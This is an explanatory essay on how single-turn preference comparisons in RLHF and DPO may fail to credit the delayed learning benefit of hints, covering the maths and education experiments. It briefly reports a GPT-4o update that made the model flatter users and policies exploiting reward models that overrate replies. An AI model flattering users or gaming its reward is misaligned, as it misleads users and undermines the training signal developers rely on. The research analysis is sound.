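# Single-turn preference comparisons and the delayed payoff of reasoning support

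## How a comparison of two replies becomes a training signal

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as language models, programs that predict the next piece of a text. At that stage, a model can continue almost any document but has no special tendency to answer a question well. Developers add that tendency afterwards, and one of their main tools is a simple judgment in which someone looks at two possible replies to the same message and picks the better one. The methods that use many such judgments to change the model are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who criticize the practice in *Position*, call it the dominant paradigm for aligning language models with human values.

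### From choices to scores

A single-turn comparison starts with a conversation history, which is everything up to and including the user's latest message. The history may be one question or twenty turns long. The developer has a model write two candidate replies, A and B. A rater, who may be a paid annotator, a user of the product or another AI model, reads the history and both replies and chooses the better one without seeing what follows. Developers collect these choices over many histories.

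The choices cover only the replies that raters happened to read. To score new ones, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which takes a history and a reply and returns a number, r. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking competitors from paired contests:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

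If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 0.5. A score gap of 1 in A's favor raises it to 0.73, and a gap of 3 raises it to 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The error for each pair is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.31 when the chosen reply scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

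The formula uses only the difference between two replies' scores, so adding ten to the score of every reply to a message leaves all the predictions unchanged. A score therefore ranks a reply against other replies to the same message, but doesn't measure in absolute terms how much good the reply does anyone.

The last step trains the assistant, which is treated as a policy, a rule that gives each possible reply a probability based on the conversation so far. The policy generates replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting model, because a policy trained only to maximize the score tends to produce replies that the reward model overrates. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy gives each reply a probability proportional to its probability under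 the starting model times e^(r/β), where r is the reply's score. Suppose β is 0.5 and the starting model is equally likely to give A or B. A one-point advantage for A, which corresponds to raters preferring A by 73 to 27, then makes A about 7.4 times as likely as B, so the policy gives A about 88% of the time when it chooses between the two.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy without a separate reward model. It rearranges that last relation to express a reply's score as β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a constant shared by all replies to the message. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and adjusts the policy to predict the raters' choices.

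With or without a reward model, the result of training can be no better than the raters' choices. Ghafouri and colleagues identify three assumptions in the pipeline: that raters have a preference between the replies, that the task captures it, and that pooling recovers the true signal where raters disagree. They are mostly worried about the first two. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable, so their votes differ because they are answering different questions. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Harm is a contested subject, though, and the researchers accept that raters probably do hold stable preferences where one reply is clearly better. A comparison between a hint and a finished answer seems to fall between these cases.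 Both replies may be correct and well written, and raters cannot tell from the word "helpful" whether the user wanted the problem solved or wanted to be able to solve it.

### A conversation as a one-step decision

This procedure sets up what decision theorists call a contextual bandit problem, in which the decision-maker sees a context, takes one action, and receives one reward, and then the episode ends. The horizon, meaning the number of steps over which reward is counted, is 1. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that most preference-training methods treat every task this way, including dialogue.

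A conversation with user messages x₁ to x_H and assistant replies y₁ to y_H can be converted into a single-turn example by treating everything before the final reply as one long context and training the policy on y_H alone. Gao and colleagues note that DPO's inventors did this with Anthropic's public set of conversations with helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

A long context makes the method multi-turn in one respect, which is that the rater can judge a reply against the earlier conversation. A rater with twenty earlier turns on the screen can see that the user has already tried one approach, misread a definition and asked for no spoilers, and can mark down a reply that ignores all this. But the rater chooses before the user has responded to the new reply or made another attempt, so the rater can't see how either turns out. A conscientious rater may try to predict what will happen. The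 label then reflects that forecast, which could be good or bad, and the training procedure can't check it against what actually happens.

In their multi-turn treatment, Gao and colleagues model the user's next message as a draw from a probability distribution T that depends on the history and the reply, so a different reply leads to a different distribution of continuations. They define the value of a reply, Q(s, y), as the expected reward if the assistant gives reply y at history s and then follows a stated policy until the conversation ends. When the horizon is 1, there is no next message, and the value is just the reply's immediate score.

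Tests of assistants can be divided in a similar way. In *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey since extended to April 2026, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) separate static evaluation, where the conversation histories are fixed in advance, from interactive tasks, where the model's reply affects what it sees next. Tutoring is one of their examples of an interactive task, because an intervention can change what the student writes back. They class MT-Bench, a widely used set of 80 two-turn dialogues, as largely static. Its second question is the same whatever the model replied to the first.

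Another complication is that the earlier replies in the training data usually come from a different assistant or an older version of the same one, whereas in use the policy continues conversations it has shaped. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch covariate shift and regard it as a main weakness of last-turn training. It could matter a good deal for an assistant that gives hints, because its users will often be halfway through an attempt, and a dataset in which the earlier turns mostly gave full answers will contain few examples of this.

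The one-step description still suits some requests. Someone who wants a sentence translated, or the boiling point of acetone, reads the reply and leaves, so a comparison of the replies alone covers about as much of the interaction as it should.

### Reasoning support and the direct answer

Suppose a student is asked for the chance that two rolled dice both show a six, given that at least one does. The student got 1/6, the answer key has 1/11, and the student asks an assistant why. In one possible reply, the assistant explains that 11 of the 36 equally likely rolls contain a six, and only one of those 11 is a double six. In another, it asks the student to list every roll with at least one six and count them. If the student counts 11, the assistant has little left to explain. If the student counts 12, the double six is probably on the list twice, and the assistant can ask whether any roll appears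 more than once.

The second reply is reasoning support. Such replies help a person work a problem out, using hints, questions or requests for an attempt, for example, instead of giving a finished answer. The explanation may also teach a student who reads it closely, but more of the counting exercise's benefit comes later, in the student's next message or in an exam the following week. This later benefit is the reply's delayed payoff, and a rater who compares the two replies side by side has to choose before any of it arrives.

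Often the direct answer is better. A person settling a bet about the dice wants 1/11. A nurse converting a dose in a hurry needs the number, as does anyone who wants the result and has no use for the skill. A hint also does little for a learner who lacks the background to act on it, or who has already tried three times and needs to see a worked example. In these cases, a rater who picks the finished answer has judged correctly, and that choice gives a sound training signal.

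The choice is hard because the student and the gambler can type the same words. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that an assistant has only the current interaction to go on and rarely knows the user's full situation or what the user will do with the reply.

### What developers ask of their assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave, and both documents address the user's own thinking. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these values as a basis for good judgment in situations that instructions do not cover. One of the five is human agency, which means strengthening people's "ability to understand, choose and act for themselves," according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates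 Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the aim as helping users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals.

The new text also covers what an assistant may assume about a user. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them.

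The wording, at least, has changed. In the general principles of the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) had tied users' autonomy to their ability to "use and customize the tool according to their needs." A user can have plenty of this freedom to direct the assistant and still understand nothing of the answer. It is unclear how much the change will matter in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the new document philosophically and practically similar to the old one. His main new complaint is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, and so give little guidance in difficult cases. Deciding whether to give a hint or the answer to a user whose purpose is unclear would be a difficult case.

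Anthropic's counterpart is its constitution for Claude. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should not foster reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, but reliance that the person "would endorse on reflection" is acceptable. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can just supply it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities. This distinction is close to the one between the gambler and the student.

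OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the October 2025 revision added a separate section discouraging behaviour that could contribute to isolation or to emotional dependence on the assistant. That section does not rule out users having the assistant do all their homework.

### What is known about current practice

These documents set targets for model behaviour but do not explain in detail how models are trained to meet them. When the first Model Spec came out in 2024, Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* welcomed it because it would finally give outsiders some basis for telling intended behaviour from side effects of training. OpenAI states that the Spec leaves out the exact training recipe for a given behaviour and is not a full account of the training stack. It adds that different behaviours often require different techniques,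 but does not say which technique is used for which behaviour. Anthropic's constitution likewise mentions reinforcement learning only in general terms.

Disclosures since the start of 2025 suggest that the training signal comes from a mixture of sources, including user feedback. In May 2025, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter people, OpenAI disclosed that the update had included an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such a rating usually applies to a single reply, so it also has a short horizon, although the person giving it does at least have the problem in question. Later notices are vaguer. In its March 2026 release notes, OpenAI describes GPT-5.3 Instant as an update that "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. It is unclear from the notes whether the feedback entered training as ratings,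 as comparisons or as complaints that staff read and acted on. In the same notes, OpenAI reports that it cut one model's default thinking time in January 2026 after observing that users prefer faster responses. This was a change to a product setting and involved no training, but it clearly shows an immediate preference affecting what users get.

Training also uses automatically checked rewards, which are important for mathematics and programming. A program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs its code against tests, without a human rater. The Chinese developer DeepSeek described using this method for its R1 model in January 2025, and it kept preference-based reward models for general requests whose answers no program can check. OpenAI reports that its models now learn through reinforcement learning to show their work on hard calculations, which earlier versions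 of the Spec had to advise. These checks grade the assistant's solution, but they don't measure whether the user could solve the next problem alone.

Developers also use comparisons to evaluate finished models. OpenAI reported that expert reviewers preferred o3-pro, released in June 2025, to o3, which uses the same underlying model, in every category tested and in key fields including education. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether the reviewers compared single replies or whole conversations.

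Public sources only partly show how far leading developers still rely on single-turn comparisons. The two-reply comparison remains the standard starting point in published research, and Ghafouri and colleagues still described it that way in 2026. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic have not made public how much weight they give it alongside user ratings and automatic checks. They also do not say, in these documents, how often their raters see later turns or whether any reward depends on how the user fared afterwards. The methods may also be changing. CNA reports that, with the October 2026 revision, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and said it was exploring new training methods to help them internalise the Spec's principles.

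## The argument that single-turn comparisons miss later benefits

Several groups of researchers think that asking raters to choose before a reply has had any effect pushes assistants away from replies like the dice student's counting exercise. Applied to reasoning support, their argument has five premises:

1. Part of the benefit of reasoning support comes after the reply, either later in the conversation or once it has ended.
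2. In a single-turn comparison, the rater sees the history and the two replies, but nothing that follows.
3. The rater's choice therefore reflects qualities visible in the replies, or a forecast of what each reply will lead to.
4. Raters often make no forecast, or make one that errs in favor of direct answers.
5. Training makes the kinds of reply that raters choose more likely.

If all five are true, training on these comparisons pushes an assistant toward giving finished answers, even when a hint would have helped the user more.

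The premises need different kinds of support. Raters can't see what follows, by the definition of a single-turn comparison. The premise that training follows their choices fairly describes RLHF and DPO, although a developer can offset the effect with other training signals. Experiments on learning are needed to test whether hints help people later. Most of the theoretical dispute is about premise 4, because a rater who predicts well can credit a hint with benefits that haven't appeared yet.

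### Who makes the argument

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that the quality of a reply can change dramatically depending on what the assistant does afterwards. Users usually want a direct answer, but a chatbot that lacks a necessary detail may do better to ask for it. A rater can hardly tell which reply is better without seeing how the user reacts and what the chatbot does with the information. Lang and colleagues warn that collecting preferences over such intermediate replies could introduce "destructive biases." They propose comparing whole conversations instead, and tested this in simulated lessons.

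Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, come closest to stating premise 4. They observe that language models often answer an ambiguous question by picking one meaning without saying so. In their example, GPT-4 and Gemini each answer about one sport when a user asks about "football." Zhang and colleagues suspect that annotators are partly responsible, because people who judge a single turn may prefer "complete but presumptuous answers" to a clarifying question, which leaves the request unfulfilled. They did not measure whether annotators behave this way.

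*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that a high score on every turn does not guarantee a good final result. In its example, a user wants to write an engaging article. An assistant trained on single turns may draft a good introduction and a good list of conclusions when asked for each, but the sections may still not fit together. Asking whether the conclusion should keep the tone of the introduction would help the article more, even though the question adds no text. The paper says that single-turn training reduces a model's incentive to ask such questions, and that common models favor direct answers as a result.

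The 2024 paper by Gao and colleagues often appears alongside these. Its objections to one-step training and covariate shift have little to do with what raters can foresee, but its mathematics helps to locate any fault in single-turn comparisons. Suppose two conversations branch from the same history, one through each candidate reply, and the current policy continues both to the end. The difference between the two final rewards is then an unbiased estimate of the difference in value between the replies. Gao and colleagues point out that any optimizer built for single-turn comparisons can learn from that difference. Any fault therefore lies in what the comparison measures rather than in the act of comparing two replies.

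Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make the broadest version of this argument in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*. They focus on emotional support and life advice, where the reply a person wants to hear may differ from the one that helps. Labels from a single session are easy to collect, but in their view they give too much weight to soothing the user and keeping the conversation smooth. Anderson and colleagues add that using a longer horizon creates a credit-assignment problem. Later outcomes are sparse, noisy and hard to trace to particular replies, so optimization tends to favor whatever signal is plentiful. They don't discuss tutoring, and flattering a user is a different failing from solving a student's homework, but in both cases the rater rewards something visible now without seeing the harm it does later.

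The same concern appears in work on automatically computed rewards. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) trains assistants to draw out what users need by giving each question an immediate reward for the information it elicits. Because this reward ignores later effects, the method adds a second term that estimates how well the rest of the conversation will go.

Most of these examples involve an assistant that is missing information. The benefit of a clarifying question appears in the assistant's next reply, so a rater who saw one more exchange would usually know whether the question had worked. In reasoning support, the assistant often knows the answer already, and the benefit is in what the person becomes able to do. The argument still applies, but the benefit comes later and is harder to observe. One more exchange might show that the dice student counted 11 rolls, but not whether the student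 can handle a similar problem in next week's exam.

### The value of a reply

To state the argument precisely, it helps to write out the value of a reply as a sum:

Q^π(s, y) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s, y, π, T].

The history s, the reply y and the distribution T of the user's responses are as before. The immediate benefit of the reply is r₀, and r₁, r₂ and so on are benefits at later steps, which may include events after the conversation, like an exam. The policy π generates the assistant's later replies, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later benefits count. At γ = 1 a benefit next week counts as much as one now, and at γ = 0 only r₀ counts.

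Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, observe that developers who train a chatbot as if each turn were a separate task effectively set the discount factor γ to 0. They call this "an unexplained decision," since reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards over a whole task. One reason to choose a short horizon deliberately may be that rewarding an assistant for a user's later behavior gives it an incentive to influence that behavior.

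Wu and colleagues use a similar formula. They give the entire conversation one reward, measured against the user's goal, and define a reply's score as the average of that reward over the conversations that could follow. Neither formula specifies what counts as a benefit. The reward in *CollabLLM* combines task success, a penalty for length and an AI judge's rating of engagement, so it would not include a student's ability to solve the next problem alone, however far ahead the calculation extended.

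### A worked example

Suppose the assistant can give a student either a full solution or a guiding question. The solution scores 1 and the question scores 0 on visible quality, meaning what a rater can appreciate by reading the reply. The student later faces a similar problem without help, with a 0.4 chance of success after the solution and 0.6 after the question. Success is worth 10. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

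With γ = 1, the solution has a value of 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 and the question has a value of 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the question is the better reply.

A rater who judges by visible quality sees a one-point advantage for the solution. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this rater prefers the solution with probability σ(1), or 0.73. A rater who judges by total value sees a one-point advantage for the question and prefers it with the same probability. The two raters are equally consistent, so their labels alone give no reason to trust one over the other.

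Training then amplifies the difference. If the starting model gives each reply half the time, the average value to the student is 5.5. With the same penalty strength as in the earlier example, a one-point advantage raises the favored reply's share to about 88%. Training on the visible-quality labels therefore produces an assistant that usually gives the solution. The average value falls to about 5.12, so students are worse off than if the developer had skipped this round of training. Training on the total-value labels instead raises the average to about 5.88.

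Hiring more raters who judge visible quality wouldn't help, because ten thousand of them would give the developer a very accurate estimate of the wrong quantity, 0.73.

The example also depends on how much later success is worth. The question raises the chance of later success by 0.2, so it makes up for its lower visible quality only if that success is worth more than 5. For a problem the student will never meet again, the full solution is better, and the visible-quality rater is right to prefer it.

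### Two cases with the same labels

So far the example shows only that visible-quality raters can mislead training. A stronger claim is that no algorithm, however clever, could correct for them using their labels alone. The proof needs a second case in which the later probabilities change places:

| Reply | Visible quality | Later success, case 1 | Total value, case 1 | Later success, case 2 | Total value, case 2 |
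|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 1 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.6 | 7 |
| Guiding question | 0 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.4 | 4 |

Case 2 might describe beginners who lack the background to make use of a question. Assume that the later problem comes up in an exam, so no conversation in the training data records how the student did. Assume also that the histories and replies look alike in both cases.

Visible-quality raters respond only to the 1 and the 0, which are the same in both cases, so they choose the solution with probability 0.73 in both. Any training algorithm that learns about the replies only through these labels therefore receives data from the same distribution in both cases and must produce the same policy. But the best reply is the question in case 1 and the solution in case 2, so that policy must fall short in at least one of them.

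Let p be the probability that the trained policy asks the question. On average, it loses 1 − p points in case 1, where each solution loses one point, and 3p points in case 2, where each question loses three. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss asks the question a quarter of the time and loses an average of 0.75 points in either case, however large the dataset is.

The proof applies only to the labels. A developer might well be able to tell the two cases apart by studying students' exam results or consulting research on teaching, but would have to bring that information into the training somehow.

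*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) contains a similar result. In one example, an agent chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The agent should gamble if the prize is 11, which makes the gamble worth 0.5 on average, but not if the prize is 9, which makes it worth −0.5. A rater who always picks the better of two observed outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both versions, so even infinitely many of these preferences can't determine whether the agent should gamble.

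The same 2022 paper contains a result about one-step comparisons, which the best-known language-model projects had used. If raters judge only the immediate reward, the discount factor doesn't affect their choices, although it can change which policy is best. In the worked example, the question leads by 6 to 5 at γ = 1 and the solution leads by 2.6 to 2.4 at γ = 0.4, but the visible-quality labels are the same at both values.

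Adding up the single-turn reward model's scores over a whole conversation does not solve the problem, because the raters' choices fix only the differences between scores. Suppose a student reaches the answer after four guiding replies, where a full solution would have taken one. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the reward model's predictions, but it gives the guided conversation 30 extra points relative to the short one. Subtracting 10 from every score puts the guided conversation at a 30-point disadvantage instead. The assistant would thus try to prolong conversations or cut them short depending on an arbitrary constant. Knox and colleagues prove in general that this problem affects tasks of varying length when raters judge by immediate reward, and they found such biases toward or against ending a task in their 2023 experiments with small grid worlds.

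### Raters who look ahead

The proof assumes that raters judge only what is in front of them, but raters can also consider what a reply will lead to. An experienced teacher comparing the two replies to the dice student might choose the counting exercise because she expects the student to count wrongly, notice the mistake, and remember it. If she is right, her label reflects the later benefit even though she never saw it.

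The formal version of this objection is in the 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues. They consider raters who judge by regret, which is how much a decision reduces the total expected benefit compared with the best decision available. Let Q*(s, y) be the value of a reply when the assistant continues in the best possible way, and let V*(s) be the value of the best reply at that point. The difference between them,

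A*(s, y) = Q*(s, y) − V*(s),

is the optimal advantage. It is 0 for the best reply and negative for every other reply, and regret is the same number with its sign reversed. In case 1 of the example, if we take 5 and 6 to be the values under the best continuation, the question has an advantage of 0 and the solution has an advantage of −1.

When a rater of this kind compares two replies to the same history, V* cancels, so the gap between their advantages equals the gap between their values. A reward model trained on the labels therefore estimates optimal advantage, even if the developer thinks it estimates immediate reward. Choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn is then the best strategy for the whole conversation. Each score already reflects what comes later, so the discount factor that developers seemed to have set to 0 no longer matters.

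If raters judge by regret, ordinary single-turn training can reward reasoning support without any change to the code. Knox and colleagues think such judgments may help explain why the standard method has worked so well despite assumptions that look unjustified. They offer this as a reinterpretation of how developers trained ChatGPT and similar systems, but they ran no experiments on language models to check whether the raters had judged by regret.

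A 2022 study by Knox and colleagues provides some evidence about human raters in a simpler setting. Participants compared short segments of a delivery van's route on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned money for reaching its destination and lost money for other things, including hitting a sheep. After excluding participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. A model based on regret predicted these choices with an average error of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for a model based only on the rewards within each segment and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 57%, and the reward model about 54%. The participants took account of where the van was heading, although neither model predicted their choices closely.

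Those participants had advantages that a person rating chatbot replies lacks. The researchers had taught them the rules and let them drive the van before asking for any preferences. The grid also responded the same way every time. Knox and colleagues note that the regret model assumes people can recognize a good decision, and that this will be less true where they have less expertise.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to language models. They hold that people judge a partial line of reasoning by imagining how it continues and comparing it with alternatives. In their example, a rater who expects a good continuation prefers the segment on the better path, while a rater who imagines a bad one may prefer the other segment. They conclude that developers who treat such judgments as scores for the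 segment alone misread them.

Kim and colleagues base this account of human judgment on psychological research into mental simulation and counterfactual thinking. Their experiments test the training method. For mathematics, they built about 69,000 comparisons by labelling correct solutions as preferred to incorrect ones, and for general requests they used a synthetic dataset of replies from four Qwen models. Their method did better than DPO in most tests, scoring 80.5% against 77.3% on grade-school mathematics problems with a small Qwen model. Regret may well be a useful training objective, but these results don't measure how well people forecast. In the formal setup, evaluators also see complete trajectories before judging the parts, which is more than a single-turn rater sees. The steps they judge are parts of a model's own solution, with no student replying in between.

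Part of the theory even gives some support to premise 4. Kim and colleagues argue that a rater who judges by regret will tend to mark down a successful solution when its ending is hidden, because it could still go wrong. A guiding question is similarly unfinished. Marking it down is correct if the penalty matches the true risk that the student gets stuck, but a rater who overestimates that risk will prefer the finished answer even after looking ahead.

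### What a good forecast requires

A rater who wants to judge the guiding question by its value must predict how this user will respond and what the assistant will do next.

The user is hard to predict because the student and the gambler can send the same message. Suppose a fraction f of those asking are students who will face a similar problem later, and the rest are gamblers. The average value of the solution is 1 + 4f, and that of the question is 6f, so the question is better only if more than half are students. A rater who understands very well how students learn could still pick the wrong reply by guessing wrong about who is asking.

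The assistant's later behavior matters just as much. Suppose the dice student counts 12 rolls. A capable assistant asks whether any roll appears twice, and the student finds the duplicate. A weaker one repeats its original question until the student gives up. If the chance of later success after the guiding question is 0.6 with the capable assistant but 0.3 with the weaker one, the question's value is 6 with the capable assistant and 3 with the weaker one. The full solution needs no follow-up, so its value stays at 5. An accurate forecaster who knows that the weaker assistant will follow up should prefer the solution, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 0.88 for that choice.

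That label is correct when the rater gives it, but it can go out of date. If the developer later teaches the assistant to follow up properly, the guiding question becomes the better reply, but the old comparison still favors the solution. Until then, training on that comparison makes the assistant ask fewer guiding questions, so it gets less practice following them up.

A rater could instead imagine an ideal assistant handling the later turns, as the optimal advantage in the 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues requires. This works if training succeeds at every turn, because the assistant also learns the good follow-ups the rater imagined. But if training only partly succeeds, the assistant learns to ask questions that it can't follow up, and its students get 3 points of value instead of the 5 they would have gotten from the solution.

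Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, show how such labels can mislead an algorithm. In their example, state s₁ looks better when the optimal policy continues from it, with a score of 20. In data from a weaker policy, state s₂ looks better, with a score of 10. Both preferences are correct for the policies behind them, but an algorithm that assumes all the data came from the optimal policy wrongly attributes the apparent contradiction to chance in the environment. Cho and colleagues fix the problem by recording which policy produced each piece of behavior. They tested this on simulated robots, where this information is easy to keep. In a single-turn comparison, the rater only imagines the continuation, and nobody records which assistant the rater had in mind.

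Gao and colleagues deal with changing policies by generating new data in every round of training. The current assistant produces the histories, both candidate replies and both continuations, so the estimated values apply to that version of the assistant. To do the same with human forecasts, researchers would have to collect new judgments as the assistant changed and tell raters enough about the current version to predict its next few replies.

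### Where "cannot" applies

A rater can underestimate the benefit of reasoning support by a good deal and still give the right label, as long as the solution's visible advantage is small compared with what is at stake later. In case 1, the question raises the chance of later success by 20 percentage points, but a rater who values later success correctly will prefer the question if they expect a gain of more than 10. A rater who estimates the chances at 0.45 with the solution and 0.55 with the question values both replies at 5.5 and is indifferent, while one who estimates them at 0.42 and 0.58 prefers the question.

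Raters may also differ. If 30% of them forecast accurately and the other 70% judge visible quality, they choose the question about 41% of the time, so the result still favors the solution, but less strongly than before. In this example, the majority switches to the question once more than half of the raters forecast accurately. Random errors in individual forecasts partly cancel out in a large pool, but a shared tendency to underrate hints doesn't, and premise 4 depends on such a tendency.

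Single-turn comparisons therefore cannot credit delayed payoff when raters do not forecast. The two-cases proof shows that this holds for any amount of data and any algorithm that learns only from those raters' labels. No such proof is available for raters who do forecast. Whether their comparisons credit reasoning support is an empirical question that depends on how accurately they predict what particular users and a particular assistant will do, and on the direction of their errors. The errors could even favor reasoning support, since a rater who greatly admires teaching by questions might train an assistant to quiz the nurse who needs a dose converted.

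## Evidence on later benefits and on raters' foresight

To find out whether reasoning support helps people later, researchers have to give some learners guidance and others direct answers, then test everyone without help. A third group that works alone is also useful, because guided learners can do better than those given answers but no better than those who practiced without help. Separate evidence on whether raters can foresee the benefit comes from what people believe they have learned and which kinds of reply they choose.

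### Hints, answers and an unaided exam

The experiment closest to this design took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions with nearly a thousand students, covering about 15% of the semester's curriculum. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam without laptops. Every exam problem tested the same idea as a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted toward the students' grades.

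The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only in the practice period. Some students had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a plain chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4 with an instruction to help with the problem at hand. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran the same model with a longer prompt. That prompt included the correct solution, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to ask for the student's work first, begin with as little information as possible, and never give the full solution.

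Adding each estimated effect to the average of the books-only group gives these scores:

| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students with GPT Base did much better in practice than those with books alone, but then scored 17% lower on the exam. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had almost no effect on the exam. That last estimate has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly range from about three points worse than books alone to two points better.

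In a single-turn comparison, a rater picks the better of two replies, so the gap that matters for training is between the two chatbots, about five points on the exam. With a gain that small, later success in the worked example would have to be worth more than 20, instead of 5, for the guiding question to be the better reply. Reasoning support can therefore have a later benefit and still be the worse reply in many cases.

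The two chatbots differed in more than their use of hints. GPT Tutor had the solutions in its prompt, whereas GPT Base had to work them out. In 2023, when Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Students might have done badly on the exam because they had learned mistakes from GPT Base.

The researchers checked this by matching each exam problem to its practice problem. Students using GPT Base did worse on practice problems where it tended to make logical errors, but no worse than usual on the matching exam problems. The evidence on arithmetic errors was less clear. They lowered practice scores about as much as logical errors did, although students who read the solutions should have found them easier to catch. Bastani and colleagues conclude that most students were copying answers. The most common message to GPT Base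 was a request for the answer, while students using GPT Tutor increasingly offered their own attempts.

In a later set of experiments, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) largely removed the problem of wrong answers by giving OpenAI's GPT-5 the solution to every problem in advance (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*). They recruited American adults online to solve fraction problems, and about half could consult the assistant in a sidebar. Typing "answer?" was enough to get a solution. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

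In the first experiment, people who had had access to the assistant solved 57% of these problems, against 73% for people who had worked alone throughout. Part of that gap may have come from excluding anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but kept weak participants who had passed with the assistant's help. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with an unaided pretest instead. The gap among the remaining 585 participants was smaller, 71% against 77%, but still statistically significant. Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern for reading comprehension.

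They also asked the AI group in the second experiment how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) had mainly wanted answers, while 27% had wanted hints or clarifications. Those who wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%, while those who wanted hints solved 76% and skipped 5%. Their pretest scores on fractions had been about equal. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for hints may have been more patient or more interested from the start.

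The control group, which had no help, solved 77% of the final problems, about the same as people who asked for hints. In Turkey, GPT Tutor's users also did about as well as students who had only books. In both experiments, guidance seems to have prevented a loss rather than produced a gain. This doesn't change which reply a rater should prefer, since the alternative is the direct answer, but it matters for any claim that hints teach people more than practicing alone.

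### What the learner does next

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. All used Python regularly, and none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, and half could consult an assistant that would write complete, correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

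Programmers with the AI assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower, out of 27, than those without it. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% and 67%, a slightly wider gap than those points imply. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The scores differed most on questions about debugging. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

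Because the experiment compared AI with no AI, it doesn't test hints against answers. The screen recordings say more about that. Shen and Tamkin watched them and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
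| Relied on the assistant to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Took generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The highest scorers complicate the case for reasoning support because they received finished code, as did the four people who pasted it in and scored 39%. Shen and Tamkin observe that the two patterns look nearly the same, apart from the high scorers' follow-up questions. Only two people followed the high-scoring pattern, and nobody assigned them to it. Programmers who stop to ask about code they could just submit would probably learn more than others, whichever assistant they used.

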